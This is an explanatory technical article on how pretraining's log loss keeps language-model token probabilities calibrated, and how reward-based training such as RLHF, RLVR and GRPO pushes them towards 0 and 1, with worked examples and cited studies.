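# Output probabilities after reinforcement learning: action policies or predictions?

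## Predicting a token and choosing a token

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next. In the first phase of training, these probabilities are forecasts. The network reads a passage that somebody has already written, and training scores the probability it gave to the token that followed. Most models in public use then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own text, a grader marks the result, and training adjusts the same probabilities so that good marks become more common. Training no longer scores them as forecasts. They still add up to one and come from the same layer of the network, and people still read them as a measure of how sure the model is. Whether that reading is correct depends on what each phase trains the probabilities to do.

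### From text to a distribution

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score z, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

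Most programs also let the user set a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1. For two tokens, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature is a setting of the sampling program and doesn't change the network, so "the model's probabilities" ordinarily means those at temperature 1.

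### Two ways to train the same numbers

Pretraining teaches a network to forecast the next token at each position in an enormous body of existing text. Its forecasts are scored by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on that token gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. A model with only this training is called a base model.

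A base model responds to a question by predicting the text that follows. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline for gambling rules and some calendar facts, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Part of that further training is still prediction, because instruction tuning, usually the next stage, applies the same log loss to example answers in a question-and-answer format.

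In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward, and training changes the agent's policy so that the reward is large on average. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) applies this to text by treating the text so far as the state and the tokens of the vocabulary as the actions, with a single reward when the response is complete. The network needs no new part for this because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, its softmax output is already a policy.

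In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model then writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, developers usually add a cost for straying from the starting point, the KL penalty. The quantity to maximise is then

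expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref, the reference model, is a saved copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions (its formula comes below), and a larger β allows less movement.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program extracts the final answer from the response, and the reward is 1 if that answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check may be a set of unit tests. RLVR is the usual way to train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Many developers of these models have dropped the KL penalty.

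In pretraining, the model's probabilities have no effect on the next token, because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, they help determine which token comes next, and the reward depends on what follows. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) describes this as a change from distribution estimation, where the goal is to match the distribution that generated the text, to response prediction, where the goal is to output a correct response.

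### Credence, calibration and the scoring of forecasts

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. One cannot check a single credence of 0.7 against a single outcome, but one can check many of them together. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The common measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe the procedure. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten of them; in each bin take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers; then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

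ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

A perfect ECE is zero, but a low ECE doesn't show that confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows only that 70% of a batch of answers are right can assign 0.7 to every answer and score zero. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore treat calibration as necessary but not sufficient for truthful confidence.

A language model's "confidence" can refer to several numbers. The answer-token probability is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its final answer, given everything it wrote before them. The answer frequency is the share of repeated samples, each with its own reasoning, that end in a given answer. Stated confidence is the figure the model writes in its text, such as "80%". The answer-token probability equals the long-run answer frequency at temperature 1 when the model answers immediately with a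 single token, but the two can differ when it reasons first.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one option has probability 1, 0.611 for a split of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.693 for an even split between two options.

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. The idea came from meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly. Brier's rule gives a penalty of (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score and log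 loss are both strictly proper.

The proof for log loss is short. Let p be the true probability that A is the right answer, with B the only alternative, and let q be the probability that the forecaster reports for A. The expected loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), which simplifies to q = p. The second derivative, p/q² + (1 − p)/(1 − q)², is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so q = p is the only minimum. If p is 0 or 1, one of the two terms vanishes and the best report is still p.

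With any number of options, such as the tokens of a vocabulary, the expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p_i log q_i = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The expected log loss from reporting q when the true distribution is p has two parts. One is the entropy H(p), which no report can remove. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same function to compare the policy with the reference model, and doesn't involve the true distribution.

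"True probability" here means the probability given what the forecaster knows, which may be incomplete. Waghmare and Ziegel state the result in a form relevant to language models. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecast with the best expected score is the distribution of outcomes conditional on the information available to the forecaster, so better information would change which forecast is best.

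### One set of questions, two best answers

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions about which of two obscure rivers is longer. Its training text contained almost nothing about these rivers, except that some names appeared more often than others. In each question, A is the river whose name appeared more often and B is the other. A is the right answer to 700 of the questions and B to the other 300, but the model has only name frequency to go on, so it can't distinguish the two groups.

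The right answer to each question is the same every time it is asked. The 70% describes the whole group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. Mucsányi and colleagues draw a related distinction between data uncertainty, where one input has several possible answers, and model uncertainty, which more observations could reduce. The river questions involve only model uncertainty, so a model trained on a good gazetteer could put probability 1 on the right river every time.

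Now let the model put probability q on A and 1 − q on B for every question in the group. Under log loss the algebra above applies with p = 0.7, and the best q is 0.7. Under a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model draws its answer with those same probabilities, and the expected reward is

R(q) = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is a straight line. It rises all the way, so the best q is 1.

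| Probability on A (q) | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.70 |

Statisticians call this second rule the linear score. It scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and the expected reward of a sampled answer has the same form. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the linear score is intuitively appealing but not proper, because it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the outcome they think most likely. They contrast it with the zero-one score, which rewards a forecaster whenever their top option comes true. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, since if A is right 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.51 for A gets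 the same expected score as one of 0.99. Measuring a model's accuracy under greedy decoding amounts to using the zero-one score, so a benchmark result alone does not reveal how confident the model was. Rewarding sampled answers, however, does affect the probability given to A, pushing it towards 1.

A model at 0.7 and a model at 1 can have learned the same weak clue about the rivers and favour the same answer on every question, but only the first model's probability shows how weak the clue is. The slope of the reward line is 2p − 1, so the best policy depends only on whether the true frequency p is above or below one half. A clue that is right 51% of the time and a clue that is right 99% of the time both lead to a probability of 1 on A. On the river questions, the second model has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.7, which gives an ECE of 0.3, while the first model's ECE is zero.

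If the task is to answer, the second model's probabilities are appropriate, because drawing B three times in ten would lower the average reward from 0.70 to 0.58. With greedy decoding, the first model would also get 0.70, and its forecast of 0.7 would still be readable, because the network holds the forecast and the sampling program makes the choice. Reinforcement learning on sampled answers moves the choice into the network's own probabilities, which are then no longer reserved for the forecast.

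Actual models may not reach either optimum. Pretraining brings some of them close to calibration on questions with known answers, and reward training gradually moves probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the distribution over a response's first token grew steadily more concentrated during such training, and *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that RLHF models placed nearly all their probability on a single next token. *Position: Express Your Doubts* (2026) argues that different training phases and uses of a model call for different, possibly conflicting output distributions, and that token probabilities are therefore a poor basis for estimating the probabilities of real-world events. That is a good reason for caution, though the probabilities may still carry some usable information. A base model's 0.7 on A estimates how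 often A is right among similar questions, but it is unclear what the number estimates after reward training, if anything.

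## Why a base model's probabilities track how often it is right

Calibration requires much less than reaching the lowest possible log loss on all text, which no actual network does. A model can answer most factual questions incorrectly and still be calibrated, and there is a good, partly proved argument that pretraining tends to produce such models. The argument depends on the loss being a proper score, which is why reinforcement learning puts calibration at risk.

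### How close pretraining comes to its target

Over a fixed body of text, the forecast with the lowest log loss matches the observed frequencies. If a phrase appears 1,000 times and "river" follows it 300 times, the best probability for "river" is 0.3. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares such frequencies with the predictions of Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training text. Izzo sampled contexts by length and by how often they occurred, because a plain random sample would have consisted almost entirely of strings that appear once.

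On 20% of the sample, the model's probability for any set of next tokens differed from the count-based probability by at most 0.0056. Agreement generally improved with model size and further training. However, the model and the counts differed widely on a long tail of contexts, and agreement was particularly poor for common phrases that many different tokens can follow.

Counting also gives no forecast for a string that never occurred in training, and most questions people type are new in this sense. If a base model is calibrated on new questions, copied frequencies can't fully explain why.

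### Calibration as the absence of an easy gain

Suppose that only 60% of a model's answers are right when its confidence is 0.7. Scored as a forecast of whether each answer is right, that confidence has an average log loss of 0.696. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.673. This correction requires only a rule for relabelling the model's output, with no new knowledge about any question.

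Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that this holds in general. Under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its expected loss can't be lowered by relabelling its outputs, meaning replacing each reported value with another. Among the cases where the predictor reports some value v, the only report that minimizes expected loss is the frequency with which the event happens, so relabelling v helps only if that frequency differs from v. Averaging over all values of v extends this to the predictor as a whole. They also prove an approximate version, in which the calibration error is small when relabelling can lower the loss only slightly, and vice versa.

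They call this condition local loss optimality because it compares a predictor only with relabelled versions of itself. The model that reported 0.7 on the river questions satisfies it, no matter how much a gazetteer would have lowered its loss.

Whether training reaches this condition depends on the model. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a probability by minimising log loss. One class has values spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class rises in steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The fitted curve can't follow these steps and is badly miscalibrated. A neural network is more flexible, since a few extra layers can relabel its outputs. They argue heuristically that a network should be close to calibrated once it has been trained until such relabelling would no longer lower the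 loss much.

For a model to be well calibrated, training must lower its loss on new data. Developers trained an earlier generation of image classifiers to fit small datasets exactly, which lowered the loss on the training images but not on new ones, and those classifiers were poorly calibrated. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text stays close to their training loss, and developers usually stop training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise.

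*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a particularly short version of the argument. We can take every text to which the model gives a probability above some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss equals, up to sign, the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and their share of the training distribution. If that difference isn't zero, some other s would lower the loss.

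### From wordings to meanings

Calibration is easiest to check on multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options. The researchers didn't expect the same without visible options, because the probability of one answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

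Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by grouping responses that mean the same thing. They sample many responses to a question, reduce each to a short answer, and put "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" into one group. The model's confidence is the answer frequency of its most common answer, which is the share of samples in the largest group. The model counts as right if that answer is correct. Pretraining never scores a model on such groups, so a match between answer frequency and accuracy needs an explanation.

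Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove an extension of the equivalence above. They reweight whole responses instead of relabelling a single number. When the largest group has confidence c, they multiply the probability of every string in it by a factor that depends on c, then rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1. For example, a factor of 9/14, or about 0.64, turns a confidence of 0.7 into 0.6. For any way of grouping strings, a model's confidence in its top group is perfectly calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its log loss.

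They then conjecture that pretraining leaves no gain of this kind if the reweighting is easy for the network to learn. A theorem partly supports this by showing that minimising the loss over slightly larger neural networks removes the gains that small networks could represent. The theorem is only an approximate analogue of what the conjecture needs, so the conjecture remains an assumption. The assumption is fairly weak, because it doesn't require the model's forecasts to be close to the best possible.

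It remains to say when a reweighting is easy. A language model can't adjust a whole response at once, only the probability of each next token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjustment has a simple form:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × [1 + (k − 1) · g]

Here k is the factor for the top group, and g is the probability that the response will end up in that group if it continues with this token. Suppose the top answer is Paris, its confidence is 0.7 and k is 9/14. Rescaling multiplies the probability of a first token that commits the response to Paris (g = 1) by 0.86, and raises the probability of one that commits it to Rome (g = 0) by a third. The token "The" leaves the answer open. If g is still 0.7, its probability doesn't change, and the correction comes later in the sentence.

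The proof shows that a small circuit can make this adjustment if the values of g are available, but not that training will find the circuit. At every point in the response, including before the first token, the model would for this have to be able to compute the probability that it will end up giving its most likely answer. It needn't be able to tell whether that answer is correct.

### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

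The central claim of Nakkiran and colleagues, which they present as a heuristic, is that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They tested this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original network fixed. For each question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, they sampled 50 responses from the original model and kept only the final answers. They then trained the added weights to produce those answers immediately and with the same frequencies, even when the original model had reasoned first.

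They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three response styles (a short answer, a full sentence, and step-by-step reasoning). Where the adapter matched the answer distribution closely, the original model was well calibrated. The mismatch and the calibration error were both large when models reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. These results fit the claim, but they are 15 data points from one model family on one set of questions, and most of the contrast is between reasoning and not reasoning. The smallest model's failure on sentences is stronger evidence for the claim because it involved no reasoning.

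The test could in principle detect poor calibration without an answer key. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, which requires marked answers. The models predicted this well for familiar kinds of question, but their predictions were often poorly calibrated on new ones.

### Short answers, post-training and reasoning

In their main experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition-level maths), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt included five example answers, and each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version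 of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model gets more questions wrong, but its samples also disagree more. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size.

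Other groups have found good calibration in base models using different measures. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six recent base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. Each was better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, also found base models better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones on free-form TriviaQA answers, measuring confidence as the average probability of the response's tokens.

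The argument applies to models with further training only if that training also uses log loss. Many of the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To separate the effects of each training stage, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is an alternative to RLHF that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated.

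One would expect this pattern if the loss function is what matters, but it comes from a single line of models, and DPO, unlike the reinforcement learning methods, doesn't reward sampled text. Supervised training can also harm calibration. Tan and colleagues examined Olmo 2, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage, and found that all the kinds of post-training impaired calibration. One possible reason is that log loss on a small set of example answers favours calibration on text like those examples, which may differ from the test questions. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to reinforcement learning in an earlier abstract of their paper, but to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the abstract of the conference version.

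Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, can make a model miscalibrated without any change to the network. The same base models were calibrated on maths when they answered immediately but miscalibrated when they reasoned first. Before working through a hard problem, a model usually can't predict what answer its reasoning will reach, so it can't make the small early adjustments that calibration would require, and the argument for expecting calibration no longer applies.

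The base models tended to be underconfident in this setting, which doesn't follow from the argument. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the answer 72 and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The model's confidence in 72 is 0.6, but the most common answer on GSM8K is almost always right. If it is always right, 0.6 is still a good estimate of the chance that a single response is right, and is too low only for the most common answer. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. All these confidences are answer frequencies. The probability of the answer token after reasoning is usually much closer to 1.

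### Calibrated to the text

Strictly, the argument applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text. Nobody pretrains a model on GSM8K alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data is broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each test set. They also argue that a model that can easily tell trivia from maths should be calibrated on each separately, rather than overconfident on one and underconfident on the other in a way that averages out. The argument covers only the most common answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over answers would involve far more possible reweightings than a model could learn, so the argument gives less reason to trust a probability of 0.1 on a third-choice answer than a probability of 0.7 on the first.

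Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, but they didn't test this. Kadavath and colleagues found their large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the questions listed lettered options, so the format may matter.

Log loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. If nine out of ten passages on a subject repeat a myth, the best forecast of the next such passage gives the myth a probability of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues note that base models reproduce errors from their training text, but they also show that false answers would appear even if the text contained no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When a calibrated model can't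 infer a birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, but sampling from it still produces a single date. That date looks no different from a well-known one, so only its low probability indicates that the model is uncertain.

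## Why reward maximisation pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1

Training on reward tends to remove the low probabilities that indicate a base model is guessing. Without a KL penalty, a model generally gets the highest expected reward when its probabilities are 0 and 1. Training moves the probabilities towards those values at a speed that depends on the rewards, the learning rate and the starting probabilities, and it usually ends before they reach 0 or 1.

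### The best policy lies at a corner

Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n possible responses, whose expected rewards are r₁, …, rₙ. Its overall expected reward is

J = Σ p_i r_i

A policy's expected reward is an average of the responses' expected rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It reaches that value only when all the probability is on responses that earn it. If a single response has the highest expected reward, the best policy gives it probability 1.

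With three responses, the possible distributions form a triangle in which each corner gives probability 1 to one response. Expected reward is a tilted plane over this triangle, so it is highest at a corner, or along a whole edge if two responses tie for the highest reward.

With two answers, as in the river questions, the plane becomes a straight line. A KL penalty would add curvature and could move the best point away from the corner.

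### How fast the probabilities move

Policy-gradient methods change each logit in proportion to its effect on expected reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the simplest case, in which every answer has its own freely adjustable logit:

rate of change of z_i = p_i · (r_i − r̄)

Here r̄ is the policy's current average reward, and r_i − r̄ is called the advantage of answer i. The factor p_i appears because an answer contributes to training only when the model samples it.

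Let π be the probability of A on the river questions. A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so r̄ = 0.3 + 0.4π. The advantage of A is 0.4(1 − π) and that of B is −0.4π. A's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.4π(1 − π), and B's falls at the same rate. The log-odds of A, log(π/(1 − π)), are the difference between the two logits, so they grow at

0.8 · π(1 − π)

This rate is positive for every π strictly between 0 and 1. At the calibrated value of 0.7 it is 0.168, so training keeps increasing π past that value. For a clue that is right with frequency p, the factor of 0.8 becomes 2(2p − 1), which is only 0.04 for a clue that is right 51% of the time.

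The table follows π in three cases. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, for small steps.

| Training time | 70% clue, start at 0.70 | 70% clue, start at 0.10 | 51% clue, start at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.107 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.885 | 0.236 | 0.535 |
| 100 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.724 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.971 |

A probability of 0.97 could come from the 70% clue after about 46 units of training or from the 51% clue after 1,000. If training times are equal and the starting points are well calibrated, the stronger clue still gives the higher probability. A bad starting point can reverse this order. At time 10, for example, the 70% clue that started at 0.10 has a much lower probability than the 51% clue.

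The probabilities change slowly once they are close to 0 and 1. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap between the current and the best expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, and that no better rate is possible for this method. On the river questions, ten times as much training reduces B's probability to about a tenth of what it was.

They also give an example with three answers whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 lead quickly to the best answer. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the formula initially raises the second-best answer's logit more than four times as fast as the best answer's, though the best answer still wins eventually.

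These results use the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from samples. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that, in a similarly simple setting and under certain conditions, training with sampled gradients also converges to the optimal policy with probability 1, at any constant learning rate. A language model is more complicated because it uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one question also changes the probabilities on others.

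### When several answers are right

If two answers earn the same reward, the objective gives no reason to prefer either, but training can still concentrate on one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the factor p_i. Their theorem gives the rate at which the log-ratio of any two outcomes changes:

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

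where a_i is the advantage of outcome i. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own update. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one gains more.

Suppose the prompt asks for a prime number between 20 and 30. The model gives 23 a probability of 0.5, 29 a probability of 0.3, and the wrong answer 27 a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both primes have an advantage of 0.2 and 27 has an advantage of −0.8. The logits of 23 and 29 rise at rates of 0.10 and 0.06, and that of 27 falls at 0.16. Following the equations forward gives these probabilities:

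| Training time | 23 (right) | 29 (right) | 27 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 13 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.047 |
| 59 | 0.777 | 0.212 | 0.011 |
| 1,375 | 0.934 | 0.065 | 0.0004 |

The probability of 29 rises slightly at first and then falls far below its starting value, even though 29 earned full reward every time the model sampled it. Its final probability of 0.065 does not reflect any doubt about whether 29 is prime.

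Sinha and colleagues conclude that such ratios grow exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. In this example the ratio of 23 to 29 does grow, but in the long run only as the square root of training time. Growth slows because the advantage of both primes equals the probability of a wrong answer, which shrinks as the probability of 27 falls. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that once all the probability is on right answers, every split between them earns the same reward, and the gradient is zero. A run that stops early can therefore keep much of its initial variety.

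Sampling noise can also affect which output ends up with most of the probability. Lochab and colleagues trained a small policy with three correct outputs, all equally likely at the start. Whichever output came up more often in the early samples gained probability and was then sampled even more often, until it had nearly all the probability. A rare answer has few chances to gain probability this way. If its probability is 0.01, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, and it gets no reward in the others.

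An answer may also start out more probable only because more routes lead to it. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Early in training, samples reached both destinations, but eventually nearly all of them went to the one with 35 paths, even with an entropy bonus. Their remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of its outcome. In a language model, the number of paths would correspond to the number of wordings or lines of reasoning that end in an answer.

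### Learning from groups of samples

Most reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, 64 in the original work and often 8 or 16 since. A grader scores them, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

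Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage. The algorithm uses the group mean to estimate r̄, so it doesn't need a second network to do this.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of G responses are right, the update is

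√(k(G − k)) / G × (average gradient of right responses − average gradient of wrong responses)

where each response's gradient is the direction that makes it more probable. For a group of eight, the first factor is 0.5 when four responses are right and 0.33 when only one is. It is zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong, since there is then nothing to compare. The advantage formula itself becomes zero divided by zero in these groups, and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations set the advantage to zero.

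If a model answers a question correctly with probability s, the chance that a group of G answers is uniform, meaning all right or all wrong, is s^G + (1 − s)^G. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that answered only 0.08% of maths problems correctly under one prompt, so 99.4% of its groups of eight would have been entirely wrong. A different prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then carried a signal. On a set of about 216,000 maths problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of uniform groups at 44% for groups of eight. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups were uniform at the worst point of one training experiment.

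Groups in which every answer is the same slow the movement of probabilities towards 0 and 1, but they also leave confident mistakes in place. When a model gives A a probability of 0.99 on every river question, about 92% of its groups of eight contain only A. On the 300 questions where B is right, every answer in those groups is wrong, but the groups do not correct the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what GRPO maximises. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, explain that with large groups GRPO maximises the average over questions of 2 arcsin √s, instead of the average of s itself. Although this function is curved, its average over the river questions has no maximum between 0 and 1. On these questions, s is π when A is right and 1 − π when B is right, so the slope of the average is 0.4/√(π(1 − π)), which is positive all the way to π = 1. The log-odds of A then grow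 at a rate of 0.8√(π(1 − π)), which at π = 0.99 is about ten times the rate without the division.

### Entropy in real training runs

In real models, researchers usually track the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the model's own responses. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code, without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy over 2,400 gradient steps happened in the first 200 steps, along with 76% of the gain in performance. By step 800, 94% of the fall had happened.

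Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, saw an even faster collapse in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. Its entropy started at about 0.25, the same as for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07. It dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

Some updates raise entropy. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that rewarding a likely token concentrates the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. Penalties have the opposite effects. The model samples likely tokens more often, so they receive most of the rewards. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained only on correct responses, and stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

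Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H with the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and data. They interpreted it as a trade of entropy for performance, with a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. The curve describes runs in which nothing kept entropy from falling, and later experiments suggest that performance can rise without this loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its original level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, still rose and ended higher than in the run without the bonus.

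*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. One method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test. At 3 billion parameters, the method with the best average accuracy finished with some of the lowest entropy, but at 7 billion the best method preserved more of it. The study used one model family and a single run per setting, so small differences between methods mean little. Average entropy combines doubt about the answer with variety in wording and method, so a fall in it could mean the model has lost either or both.

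How far entropy falls also depends on settings unrelated to the questions. By default, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the response. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit to 28%, with the same model and training problems, entropy rose instead of collapsing. Under the default limit, making more updates from each batch of responses made entropy fall faster. The probability a trained model gives an answer therefore depends on the model's starting point, the learning rate, the limits on each update and when training stopped, as well as the evidence for that answer.

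## What the KL penalty preserves, and the Bayesian reading of it

Under reward alone, the best probability for A on the river questions is 1. With a KL penalty, the best probability lies between 0.7, the reference model's probability, and 1, and a short formula gives the exact value. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, so some researchers describe the trained policy as the base model updated on evidence. The mathematics supports this description, but it is often hard to say what the evidence is, and the resulting probabilities are generally not calibrated.

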